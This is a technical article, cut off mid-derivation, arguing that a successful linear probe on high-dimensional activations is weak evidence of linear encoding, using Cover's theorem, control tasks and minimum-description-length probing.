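# Why linear separability in high-dimensional activations is weak evidence of linear encoding

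## What a linear probe measures and what a linear encoding would be

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression that researchers fit to a neural network's internal activity to predict a property of the network's input, such as whether a review is favorable, where a city lies, or whether a statement is true. Fitting the probe doesn't change the network. Probing is part of interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, and much of what people believe about the insides of language models comes from it. As *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) describes, researchers usually conclude that a model represents a property if a simple decoder trained on the model's activations works on items outside the training set. They have drawn this conclusion about geography, dates, emotions and pain, among other things.

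A successful linear probe is only weak evidence that a network encodes a property as a direction in its activation space, though people often draw that conclusion. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a flat boundary can split a set of points in many ways. A weighted sum of the outputs of a wide nonlinear layer can also approximate many functions of the input, even if the layer's weights are random. A probe can therefore succeed for reasons that have little to do with what the network has learned.

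### Activations, probes and held-out accuracy

For each input, a layer of a network produces a list of numbers, the activation vector $h$. Its length $d$ is the layer's width. In Meta's language model Llama-2-7B, $d = 4096$, and every layer produces one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers often use the last token's vector as a summary of the whole sentence.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave the method its name and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a model. On ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error of their probes on validation images fell almost without interruption from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block. A later layer cannot contain more information about the input than an earlier one, so the error fell because the information changed form. They illustrate this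 with a photograph of a lion and the raw bytes of an image file. The bytes hold more information, but a person could not use them to recognize the danger in time to run. A linear probe therefore measures how well a weighted sum of a layer's activations can predict a property, not whether the activations contain information about it.

For a yes-or-no property the standard probe is logistic regression. It turns a weighted sum of the activations into a probability,

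$$p(y=1 \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

and the fitting procedure picks the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ that minimize

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

The last term penalizes large weights. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses this recipe on last-token activations, with the penalty strength $\lambda$ tuned on a separate development set. For a numerical property, such as a latitude or a year of death, the usual choice is ridge regression, which minimizes

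$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i - w\cdot h_i - b)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

When a linear probe predicts a continuous property, researchers report its success as $R^2$, the share of the property's variance that the predictions account for. Whether the property is continuous or categorical, the trained probe is a linear readout, meaning a weighted sum of activations that predicts the property on a stated set of inputs. When such a readout exists, the property is linearly decodable on those inputs.

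Suppose a layer has width 2, and three favorable film reviews produce the activations (3, 1), (4, 2) and (3, 3), while three unfavorable ones produce (1, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 3). With $w = (1, 0)$ and $b = -2$, the score is the first coordinate minus 2, so all favorable reviews score above zero and all unfavorable ones below. The set is linearly separable because the vertical line where the first coordinate is 2 has one class on each side. In $d$ dimensions, the line becomes a hyperplane, a flat surface of dimension $d-1$.

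With these weights, the average logistic loss (excluding the penalty) is about 0.25. Multiplying $w$ and $b$ by ten lowers it to about 0.00003 without moving the dividing line. When the classes are separable, scaling up weights that separate them always lowers the loss, so no finite weights minimize it without a penalty. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give this as their reason for using a penalty in *RAPTOR*, because they find that labeled activations of language models are often nearly separable. Such work often has about as many labeled examples as the layer has dimensions, or fewer.

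Held-out accuracy is the share of new examples, drawn from the same source as the training set, that the probe classifies correctly. Suppose we test the probe on three new favorable reviews at (2.5, 2), (5, 1) and (1.8, 2), and one unfavorable review at (0.5, 3). It misclassifies only the review at (1.8, 2), so its held-out accuracy is 75%, compared with 100% on the training set. In real models, held-out accuracy varies with the property being probed. At the best layer of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Gao and colleagues report 94.7% for sentiment and 79.0% for hate speech.

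### The linear representation hypothesis and its versions

The step from "a probe works" to "there is a direction" draws on the linear representation hypothesis. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, state it additively: a layer represents a set of features as a weighted sum of vectors, one for each feature. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this as

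$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, \phi_i ,$$

where $\phi_i$ is the fixed direction of feature $i$ and $\alpha_i(x)$ its strength on input $x$. The famous early example comes from word vectors, where "queen" minus "king" comes out close to "woman" minus "man", as if a single gender vector led from each masculine word to its feminine partner.

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, searched Google Scholar and counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. They also found that its meaning varies among these papers.

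Part of the disagreement is about scope. Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguishes a strong form, in which all the features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak form, in which some are. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B are known counterexamples to the strong form because they arrange the days of the week in a circle. Lee and colleagues complain that the weak form is nearly impossible to refute, because its defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the linear features. They want every claim to name a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset. The choice of feature matters a lot in one of their cases, a model trained on the board game Othello, where linear probes reach only 62 to 75% accuracy for "black or white piece" but 99% for "my piece or yours".

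Authors also differ over what is supposed to be linear. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) found three readings in the literature. On the subspace reading, the differences between paired items (king and queen, man and woman) all lie along one line. On the measurement reading, a linear probe can predict the concept. On the intervention reading, adding a suitable vector changes the concept in the output without changing other concepts. Park and colleagues proved that the three readings are connected, given the right choice of inner product. But their proofs concern the vectors just before the model's output, and Lee and colleagues point out that most probing work reports its clearest results in the middle layers, where the proofs do not apply.

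Even at the final layer, an ordinary probe is less certain to isolate a single concept than the vector in those proofs. Park and colleagues build that vector from pairs of words that differ in only one concept, whereas a probe is trained on labeled examples and can pick up any correlations they contain. If the French texts in the sample were mostly about men, a probe for language could partly be detecting gender, or the reverse.

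Lee and colleagues propose splitting the hypothesis into the formation of a representation and its use. For formation, a feature counts as linearly represented if some linear map predicts it with an expected loss below a stated tolerance on the stated distribution. This definition has the advantage of being testable, but it makes any good enough linear probe a linear representation, so even an untrained network can have many of them. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) use a much stricter definition. Their "linear world model" requires the whole activation vector to be a linear function of the chosen variables, up to a constant and a small uncorrelated remainder.

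The additive hypothesis needs something in between. A variable $z$ has a linear encoding when it adds a fixed direction, scaled by its value, to the activations, whatever values the other variables take:

$$h = z\,v + r(\text{other variables}).$$

The direction $v$ may account for a tiny share of the layer's variance. It may not change when the other variables do.

### Five claims

People run together at least five claims when they report that a network "linearly represents" something. In rough order of strength:

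1. A hyperplane separates the training sample.
2. A linear readout predicts the variable on held-out examples from the same distribution.
3. The same readout, without retraining, still works under conditions absent from its training data.
4. The variable adds a fixed direction to the activations, whatever the other variables are.
5. The model uses that direction in computing its output.

High held-out accuracy, the usual standard for a successful probe, establishes the claim about held-out examples. It does not establish transfer, the fixed direction or use by the model. A probe can meet this standard without perfectly separating the training sample.

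The toy layer shows how a probe can succeed even when sentiment has no fixed direction. Suppose we add French reviews, with unfavorable ones at (1, 4) and favorable ones at (3, 7). The probe from the English reviews, first coordinate minus 2, also sorts these correctly. But changing a review from unfavorable to favorable moves the activation by (2, 0) in English, from (1, 1) to (3, 1), and by (2, 3) in French. The effect of sentiment on the activations therefore depends on the language, and the probe cannot detect this because it ignores the second coordinate.

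The claim that a variable has a fixed direction is meaningful only if the list of variables is chosen first, which is another reason to agree with Lee and colleagues that the feature should be named in advance. Without such a list, a defender of linear encoding could say here that sentiment adds (2, 0) and a separate variable, "favorable and French", adds (0, 3). The algebra is correct, but a similar decomposition is always available because any function of yes-or-no variables is a weighted sum of products of those variables.

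The list is not in strict logical order. A variable can have a fixed direction even when a particular probe for it fails to transfer, because the probe also gave weight to something that happened to correlate with the variable in training.

People use the word "direction" both for the vector that a variable adds to the activations and for the weights of a probe, but the two can differ even in a layer where everything is linear. If a favorable review adds $v = (2, 0)$ and French adds $u = (1, 1)$, a readout of sentiment that ignores language has to give $u$ a score of zero. Its weights must therefore be proportional to $(1, -1)$, which is at 45 degrees to $v$. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) make the point generally in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. If we change the coordinates of the activations with an invertible matrix, $h' = Ah$, an added direction becomes $Av$, whereas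 a readout's weights become $A^{-\top}w$. Because they transform differently, the two are different kinds of object, even though both are lists of $d$ numbers.

The weights also depend on the fitting procedure. Gao and colleagues refitted their probes 20 times, each time dropping a random fifth of the examples, and compared the resulting directions by the absolute value of their cosine, which is 1 for parallel vectors. The median across 18 combinations of model and dataset, averaged over layers, was 0.90 with a tuned penalty and 0.81 with a fixed one. *Molecules Meet Language* (2026), a study of a model of chemical structures, uses ridge regression for prediction but takes the vectors it adds to the model's internal states from ordinary, unpenalized regression. Testing whether adding a vector has the effect its label describes requires intervening on the model, which a probe does not do.

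### What "weak evidence" means

Barez and colleagues list the success of linear probes among the empirical support for the weak form of the hypothesis, alongside experiments that steer models by adding vectors. Probe success does belong on that list. The issue is how much it should count, and a standard way to say how much is the likelihood ratio. Write $E$ for "the variable has a linear encoding in this layer" and $S$ for "the probe succeeds". Then

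$$\frac{P(E \mid S)}{P(\text{not } E \mid S)} = \frac{P(S \mid E)}{P(S \mid \text{not } E)} \times \frac{P(E)}{P(\text{not } E)} .$$

The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Evidence is strong when this ratio is far from 1 and weak when it is close to 1. Even if the hypothesis makes success very probable, success is weak evidence for it when success is nearly as probable without it. Kutluozen and colleagues argue that this applies to probes, because high accuracy fits both a network whose activations follow the variable linearly and a rich feature map in which the variable is merely readable.

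Here is an illustration, with numbers chosen for the arithmetic and not measured on any network. Start at even odds. Suppose a probe succeeds with probability 0.95 when there is a linear encoding and with probability 0.80 when there is none. The ratio is about 1.19, and a success raises the probability of a linear encoding from 0.50 to

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.80} \approx 0.54 .$$

If the second number had been 0.10, the same success would have raised it to about 0.90. The experiment and its accuracy could be the same in both cases.

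On the same numbers a failure would be far more informative than a success. It has probability 0.05 with an encoding and 0.20 without, which takes the probability down from 0.50 to 0.20. (Probes can also miss encodings that exist, so 0.05 may be too kind.)

Five independent probe successes would bring the probability to about 0.70, but probes on neighboring layers of one model, or on similar datasets, are far from independent. If a probe works at layer 12 only because the layer is wide, a probe at layer 13 will very likely work for the same reason, so the second success adds almost no evidence.

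A different kind of test can add considerable evidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that after the probe has succeeded, its readout would pass a transfer test with probability 0.80 if there is an encoding and 0.20 if there is not. The likelihood ratio is 4, so a pass raises the probability of an encoding from 0.54 to about 0.83. For a real probe, the strength of the evidence from its success depends on how often it would have succeeded if there were no fixed direction to find. That depends first of all on how many labelings a hyperplane can produce in a space of the layer's width.

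## How many labelings a hyperplane can separate: Cover's theorem

There are 64 ways to label six film reviews as favorable or unfavorable. For the six English reviews in the toy layer of width 2, a straight line can separate the two classes under 32 of these labelings. If we chose each label by coin toss, a line would still separate the classes half the time. A formula gives the number of separable labelings for any number of points in any number of dimensions.

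The formula is usually named after Thomas Cover, who used it in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities* (1965) to show that a family of surfaces with $d$ degrees of freedom has a natural capacity of $2d$ points. In *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere* (submitted in 1966), Cover and Efron credit the underlying geometry to Jakob Steiner and Ludwig Schläfli. Steiner proved the two- and three-dimensional cases in 1826, as a theorem about how planes through a common point divide space, and Schläfli extended it to $d$ dimensions.

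The theorem concerns $N$ points in $d$ dimensions and a classifier that labels a point $x$ by the sign of $w \cdot x$, where $w$ holds $d$ adjustable weights. The points must be in general position, meaning that every subset of $d$ or fewer of them is linearly independent. Of the $2^N$ possible labelings, the classifier can then produce exactly

$$C(N,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k},$$

where the binomial coefficient is zero if $k$ exceeds $N-1$. As long as the points are in general position, their exact locations make no difference to the count.

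The boundary $w \cdot x = 0$ always passes through the origin, but a probe also has an offset $b$. Appending a 1 to every activation vector turns the offset into one more weight. The extra weight hardly matters at width 4,096, but it does in the plane, where a line has two weights and an offset. There $d = 3$, so six reviews have $C(6,3) = 2(1 + 5 + 10) = 32$ separable labelings.

### Adding one point at a time

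*Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964) proves the formula by adding points one by one. Suppose a hyperplane separates $N$ labeled points, and we add a new point $x$. Giving $x$ the label of whichever side it falls on keeps the set separable, and sometimes the other label does too.

The new point $x$ can take either label exactly when some hyperplane that separates the old points also passes through $x$. The weights $w$ of such a hyperplane satisfy $w \cdot x = 0$. Adding a positive multiple of $x$ to $w$ puts the new point on the positive side, and subtracting it puts the new point on the negative side. If the multiple is small enough, no old point changes sides.

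For the converse, suppose that $w_1$ and $w_2$ both separate the old points correctly but put $x$ on opposite sides. As we move in a straight line from $w_1$ to $w_2$, every old point stays on its correct side, since its score is a weighted average of two scores with the same sign. The score of $x$ changes sign along the way, so it is zero for some intermediate vector, whose hyperplane therefore passes through $x$.

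Every separable labeling of the old points therefore extends to one separable labeling of the larger set, and those that some hyperplane through $x$ can produce extend to two. It remains to count the latter. The condition $w \cdot x = 0$ is one linear equation in $d$ unknown weights, so it leaves $d - 1$ of them free. Geometrically, $w$ has to lie in the $(d-1)$-dimensional subspace perpendicular to $x$. For such a $w$, the part of an old point that lies along $x$ contributes nothing to its score. We can drop that part and keep only the point's projection onto the subspace. The projections are $N$ points in general position in $d-1$ dimensions, so there are $C(N, d-1)$ labelings of this kind, and

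$$C(N+1, d) = C(N,d) + C(N,d-1).$$

The closed formula comes from applying this rule $N-1$ times to $C(N,d)$, until a single point remains. Each application splits a term into one that keeps its dimension and one that loses a dimension. There are $\binom{N-1}{k}$ routes that lose a dimension $k$ times, and each ends at $C(1, d-k)$. A single point can take either label as long as at least one weight is left, so $C(1, d-k)$ is 2 for $k \le d-1$ and 0 for larger $k$. Adding these counts over all the routes gives Cover's sum.

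When no three points in a plane lie on a line, the smallest set that a line can fail to separate has four points. A line can separate three corners of a square, at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), under all $C(3,3) = 8$ labelings. If we add the fourth corner, (1, 1), then by the rule it can take either label in $C(3,2) = 6$ of those eight labelings. A line can therefore separate the four corners under $8 + 6 = 14$ of the 16 possible labelings.

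The new corner's label is fixed in the two labelings where (1, 0) and (0, 1) share a label and (0, 0) has the other one. The new corner must then match its two neighbors, because giving it the other label produces XOR, which is true when exactly one of two yes-or-no variables is true, or XOR's complement. No line can produce XOR because the conditions on the weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and the offset $b$ contradict each other. The two corners where XOR is true require $w_1 + b > 0$ and $w_2 + b > 0$, which add up to $w_1 + w_2 + 2b > 0$. The other two require $b < 0$ and $w_1 + w_2 + b < 0$, which add up to $w_1 + w_2 + 2b < 0$.

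If we move the fourth point inside the triangle formed by the other three, a line can still produce 14 labelings, but the two it can't produce are different. It can now produce XOR's diagonal pairing, but it can no longer separate the inner point from the three outer points.

### A sharp change at twice the number of weights

Dividing the count by $2^N$ gives the share of labelings that a hyperplane can separate:

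$$\frac{C(N,d)}{2^N} = \frac{1}{2^{N-1}}\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

The right-hand side is the probability of getting at most $d-1$ heads in $N-1$ tosses of a fair coin. When $N \le d$, there are at most $d-1$ tosses, so the probability is 1 and every labeling is linearly separable. When $N = d+1$, all but two labelings are separable. When $N = 2d$, there are $2d-1$ tosses, so getting at most $d-1$ heads means getting fewer heads than tails, which by symmetry has probability one half.

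Cover therefore proposed defining separating capacity as $2d$, or two points per adjustable weight. This confirmed a conjecture by J. Koford, who had been experimenting with such devices. This capacity differs from the better-known Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which is the largest number of points that, in at least one arrangement, a classifier can label in every possible way. For a linear classifier with $d$ weights, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension is $d$, half the capacity.

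In a wide layer the share falls from nearly everything to nearly nothing within a narrow range. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, replaces the coin-toss probabilities with a bell curve. Written with $\Phi$, the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable, his approximation is

$$\frac{C(N,d)}{2^N} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{2d-N}{\sqrt{N}}\right).$$

Llama-2-7B has width $d = 4096$, so the capacity is 8,192 points. At $N = 8000$ the fraction in brackets is $192/89.4 \approx 2.15$, and a hyperplane can separate about 98% of labelings. This falls to 50% at 8,192 points and about 1% at 8,400. Random labels therefore go from near-certain to be separable to very unlikely to be when the number of points grows by 5%. The change is more gradual with $d = 4$, where a hyperplane can separate 81% of labelings at six points, 50% at eight and 25% at ten.

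Cover also considers adding points one at a time, labeling each by a coin toss, until no hyperplane separates the two classes. The number of points added before separation fails has the same distribution as the number of tosses needed to get $d$ heads. Its mean is $2d$ and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2d}$, or about 90 points at $d = 4096$.

A probe with 4,096 weights can separate any labeling of up to 4,096 training examples in general position, whether or not the variable has a linear encoding. Separation therefore has probability 1 in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and separating the training set is no evidence of a linear encoding. Even with 6,000 examples, fewer than one labeling in $10^{170}$ cannot be separated. Many probing data sets are this small, so their activations would be separable under almost any labels, including labels unrelated to the text.

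If a probe with 4,096 weights perfectly separates 20,000 examples, well above its capacity, the labels must have some systematic relation to the activations, because arbitrary labels would have almost no chance of being separable. That relation need not be a fixed direction, since a wide nonlinear expansion of the input could also provide it.

### General position and how data break it

If we draw points at random from a distribution that gives every hyperplane through the origin zero probability, they are in general position with probability 1. Real data often have exact regularities that violate general position, and the simplest is duplication. In Llama-2-7B, every sentence that ends in a period has the same last-token vector until the first layer mixes information between tokens. A thousand such sentences give a thousand copies of one point, which a hyperplane can label in only two ways,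 all positive or all negative.

Three points on a line are a milder case. No straight boundary can separate the middle point from both ends, so only six of the eight labelings are separable, whereas all eight are when the points are not on a line. A fourth point off the line can take either label in each of the six cases, which makes 12 of the 16 labelings separable, compared with 14 when no three of the points are on a line.

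Linear encoding would itself depart from general position. Suppose two yes-or-no variables each add a fixed vector to the activations, $u$ for one and $v$ for the other, and nothing else changes. The four combinations then produce $r$, $r+u$, $r+v$ and $r+u+v$, which are the corners of a parallelogram. In a layer of width 4,096, a hyperplane could separate four points in general position under all 16 labelings. It can separate the corners of the parallelogram under only 14, for the same reason as with the square, however wide the layer is.

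Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, extend Cover's count to points that are not in general position. They describe how degenerate a set of points is by its rank $r$, the number of dimensions the points span, and its Kruskal rank $s$, the largest number such that every subset of $s$ points is linearly independent. If the two are equal and positive, the number of separable labelings is $C(N,s)$. If $s$ is positive but smaller than $r$, it lies strictly between $C(N,s)$ and $C(N,r)$.

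The example with three of four points on a line has $s = 2$ and $r = 3$ once we append the constant 1 for the offset. The lower and upper bounds are therefore $C(4,2) = 8$ and $C(4,3) = 14$, and the true count is 12. Since $r$ cannot exceed the number of weights, degeneracy can only reduce the count, so Cover's formula gives the maximum number of separable labelings.

Häberle and Bölcskei then redefine capacity for data that occupy a low-dimensional part of the space. Their capacity is the largest $N$ such that, for almost every choice of $N$ points from the data set, a hyperplane can separate at least half of the labelings. They prove that it equals

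$$2 \min_A \dim \operatorname{span}(A),$$

where $A$ ranges over all parts of the data set that have positive size, measured in the data's own dimension. If the data set consists of several components, such as different planes through the origin, the capacity is twice the smallest number of dimensions that any component spans. The width of the surrounding space drops out.

Suppose the data in a layer of width 4,096 are sparse, so that every vector is a combination of at most 50 vectors from a fixed basis, and different vectors can use different sets of 50. Each set spans a 50-dimensional component, so the capacity is 100 points, compared with 8,192 for points in general position.

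The formula takes a minimum because the definition requires the guarantee to hold for almost every sample, and a sample has a positive probability of falling entirely within the smallest component. A sample spread over many components can be separable under many more labelings than the capacity suggests. The capacity can therefore understate how separable a particular probing data set is, and the rank and Kruskal rank of the actual activations are more informative.

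Low-dimensional data do not always have low capacity, because the number of dimensions that a set spans can far exceed the number needed to move around in it. The curve

$$t \mapsto (1, t, t^2, \dots, t^{d-1})$$

is one-dimensional, since a single number fixes a point on it. Yet any $d$ different points on the curve are linearly independent, so a hyperplane can separate as many labelings of them as Cover's formula allows. Häberle and Bölcskei prove the general version: for smooth or piecewise smooth data of intrinsic dimension $s$, the capacity is at least $2s$, and it rises if the pieces bend into more directions. To find the capacity of a layer it is not enough to estimate how many factors of variation its inputs have.

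Their result is also hard to apply to a language model in practice, because the theorem counts a labeling as separable however small the gap between the classes is. Suppose the activations for some data set lie in a 300-dimensional subspace, which would give a capacity of at most 600. Adding a tiny random vector to each activation puts the points in general position again and returns the capacity to 8,192. The additional labelings need enormous weights to magnify the tiny differences, so a probe with a penalty on large weights would not fit them. The effective capacity of a penalized probe therefore depends on the strength of the penalty, which neither version of the theorem includes.

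### How often the training set fixes the label of a new point

Cover's second result concerns a new point outside the training set. He calls the point ambiguous if two hyperplanes that both separate the training set give it different labels. In that case, the training examples and the assumption of a flat boundary do not determine its label.

The proof of the counting theorem already contains the number of ambiguous cases. A new point can take either label exactly when some separating hyperplane passes through it, and this is true for $C(N,d-1)$ of the $C(N,d)$ separable labelings. If all separable labelings are equally likely, and the new point is in general position with the others, the probability of ambiguity is

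$$A(N,d) = \frac{C(N,d-1)}{C(N,d)}.$$

On the square, after labeling three corners, this is $6/8$, so the fourth corner is ambiguous three times out of four.

When there are fewer training points than weights, both counts equal $2^N$, and every new point is ambiguous. In a layer with $d = 4096$, the probability is still about 99.9% at 8,000 training points and about 98% at the capacity of 8,192. Past capacity it falls slowly. When $N$ is well above $2d$, each term in Cover's sum is about $N/d - 1$ times the one before it, so the last few terms make up nearly all of the total. Removing the last term, which is what lowering $d$ by one does, leaves a fraction

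$$A(N,d) \approx \frac{1}{N/d - 1}.$$

At three training points per weight, half of all new points are still ambiguous, and at ten per weight, one in nine is. These figures assume that the training set is separable, but a set with random labels almost never is, even at three points per weight. Cover noted that the chance of ambiguity stays high even where a separable training set is very unlikely, so he thought it misleading to expect many randomly labeled examples to determine the label of the next one.

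A probe still labels an ambiguous point, because fitting selects one of the hyperplanes that separate the training set. If coin tosses determine both the training labels and the new point's label, that prediction is right half the time. Cover's theorem therefore allows a probe for a meaningless property to reach 100% training accuracy on up to $d$ examples in general position, but its held-out accuracy would be about 50%. The number of available hyperplanes alone cannot explain the 94.7% held-out accuracy that Gao and colleagues report for sentiment.

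A classifier may generalize even when its feature space has more dimensions than there are training examples. The pattern-recognition blog 37steps advises avoiding such spaces and says not to expect generalization there, because a hyperplane can separate even randomly labeled objects when there are no more objects than dimensions. The premise is correct, but the advice goes too far. Cover's probability treats every labeling as equally likely, whereas a property such as sentiment does not assign labels at random. Favorable reviews may lie close together in the layer's activation space, in which case a new one will probably land among them. Some hyperplane may still separate the old reviews and put the new one on the wrong side, but a sensible fitting procedure is unlikely to choose it.

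Cover did not consider data that cluster by category, or training procedures that tend to place the boundary midway between the classes.

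## From separating the training set to predicting held-out cases

A probe trained on coin-toss labels, whether linear or nonlinear, gets only about half of new examples right, however wide the layer. On 1,000 new examples, its accuracy has a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points, so even 55% would be very unlikely. If one class is larger than the other, the baseline is the larger class's share. High held-out accuracy is therefore evidence that the activations are related to the labels, while separability of the training set is not.

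The argument fails if the researcher uses the new examples to choose the probe. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes to tell whether a language model's medical answers were correct, and then retrained them on shuffled labels. It measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. Averaged over all layers, the shuffled-label probes scored 0.488. At the best layer, however, they averaged 0.54 to 0.58, depending on the style of the text, and reached 0.622 for one model. The probes trained on real labels still did clearly better, at 0.71 to 0.77, but anyone who reports the best of 30 layers should compare it with the best of 30 under shuffled labels.

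The argument also fails if the new examples are not really new. In language data this happens all the time, because words recur.

### Random labels that a probe can learn

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, using a standard English corpus with 45 tags. For the control task, they drew one random tag for each word in the vocabulary and gave it to every occurrence of that word, so "dog" might always be tagged as an adverb. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, but each word has the same tag in the training and test sets. A probe that can recognize a word can therefore learn its tag. The highest possible control accuracy is the share of test words that also occur in the training set, plus lucky guesses on the rest.

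Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on control labels}.$$

On ELMo's first contextual layer, Hewitt and Liang measured the following percentages:

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
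| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe beats the linear one by 0.1 points on real tags and by 21.6 points on meaningless ones. Its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is poor evidence about ELMo because the probe could have learned almost any tag for each word.

The linear probe's 71.2% is also high. ELMo's vectors have 1,024 dimensions and the training set has about 950,000 words, far more than the separating capacity for points in general position. But occurrences of the same word presumably lie close together, so the probe needs to classify only one cluster per distinct word, and the most common words account for much of the text. *How Much is Left?* (2026), which predicts how many tokens a model has yet to write, treats using a linear probe as the answer to the selectivity concern because such a probe cannot compute its target from weak features, but a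 linear probe can still memorize.

Control tasks are most informative when they match the shortcut available in the data. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) copied hidden states from a model's written reasoning into a run where the model had to answer immediately. They trained probes to predict which states would produce the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by inferring a state's position. One control gave all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. For Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on these controls averaged AUROCs of 0.615 and 0.552, compared with 0.836 for probes trained on the real labels, so position explains only a small part of the result.

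A control task adds little if its inputs don't recur. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gave each question in a visual benchmark its own random answer letter and scored the probe on questions outside its training set. Since no question recurs, the expected control accuracy is chance, 25%, for a probe of any capacity, and selectivity is just accuracy minus chance. The same applies to the control Barez and colleagues describe, which assigns random labels to inputs without requiring that inputs recur.

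Selectivity, the real probe's score minus the control probe's, can be hard to interpret without both scores. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) reports two such cases from Pythia, a family of open language models. In probes for statistics of word sequences, the training and test sets shared no sequences, so the control probe did worse than predicting the average. Subtracting its negative $R^2$ made selectivity higher than the real probe's own score. For two properties of sentence structure, selectivity was negative throughout training, because a random label attached to a word was easier to decode than a property that depends on context.

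### How many examples the probe needs

Two probes can reach the same accuracy after very different amounts of training data. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured this difference by the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations.

Suppose Alice has the activations and the labels of $n$ examples, and Bob has only the activations. They divide the examples into blocks that end at $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$. Alice sends the labels of the first block without a model, at $\log_2 K$ bits each if there are $K$ classes. Both of them then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses the probe's predictions to encode the next one. A label to which the probe gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so good predictions are cheap. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. The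 total is the online code length,

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big),$$

where $x$ stands for the activations, $y$ for the labels, and $\theta_i$ for the weights of the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples.

In an invented example, 800 yes-or-no labels are split into blocks that end at 100, 200, 400 and 800. The first block takes 100 bits to encode for any property. Suppose the labels of one property take 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 bits each in the later blocks. This adds 30 + 40 + 80 = 150 bits, for a total code length of 250 bits. The labels of another property take 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2 bits each, which adds 100 + 160 + 80 = 340 bits, for a total of 440. The probes predict equally well by the last block, and their accuracies could be identical despite the difference in code length.

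In ELMo's layer 0, which represents words without context, a probe can even be more accurate on random control tags than on real ones. Voita and Titov's probe with two large hidden layers reached 93.7% accuracy on the real tags and 96.3% on the control tags, yet encoding the real tags took 173 thousand bits, compared with 302 thousand for the control tags. Accuracy was higher on the control tags for eight of ten probe designs, but their code length was never shorter. Voita and Titov also used a second code, which explicitly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and removes unneeded units. It kept 33 and 49 units in the two hidden layers for the real tags, compared with 214 and 137 for the control tags.

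Wang and colleagues' part-of-speech probes learned quickly in a more recent model, Pythia-410M. They reached a median held-out accuracy of 82% when trained on about 177,000 words, and still reached 72% when trained on one sixty-fourth of those words.

*Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) applies the online code to features of speech sounds, and *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) applies it to gender. Both report "compression", but the first divides the length of a code without a model by the online length, and the second does the reverse, so a score of 4 in the first would be 0.25 in the second. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) applies the method to a time-series model and adds a control task, on the expectation that a selective probe should shorten the code only for true labels.

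A short code shows that the relation is strong and easy for the chosen kind of probe to learn. But a long code is weak evidence against a linear encoding, because a probe may need many examples to find a fixed direction along which the activations vary little.

### Effective capacity

If a probe has to leave a gap between the classes, the number of labelings it can produce no longer depends on the width. Suppose that no activation vector is longer than $R$, that the hyperplane passes through the origin, and that every training point must lie at least $\gamma$ away from it on the correct side. Let $m$ be the size of a set of points for which the probe can still produce every labeling. For each choice of labels $y_i = \pm 1$ there is then a vector $w$ of length 1 with $y_i\, w \cdot x_i \ge \gamma$ for all $i$. Adding up these inequalities gives

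$$w \cdot \sum_i y_i x_i \ge m\gamma, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Big\lVert \sum_i y_i x_i \Big\rVert \ge m\gamma .$$

This must be true for all labelings. But if coin tosses decide the labels, the cross terms cancel on average, and the mean squared length of the sum is $\sum_i \lVert x_i \rVert^2 \le mR^2$. Therefore $m^2\gamma^2 \le mR^2$, or

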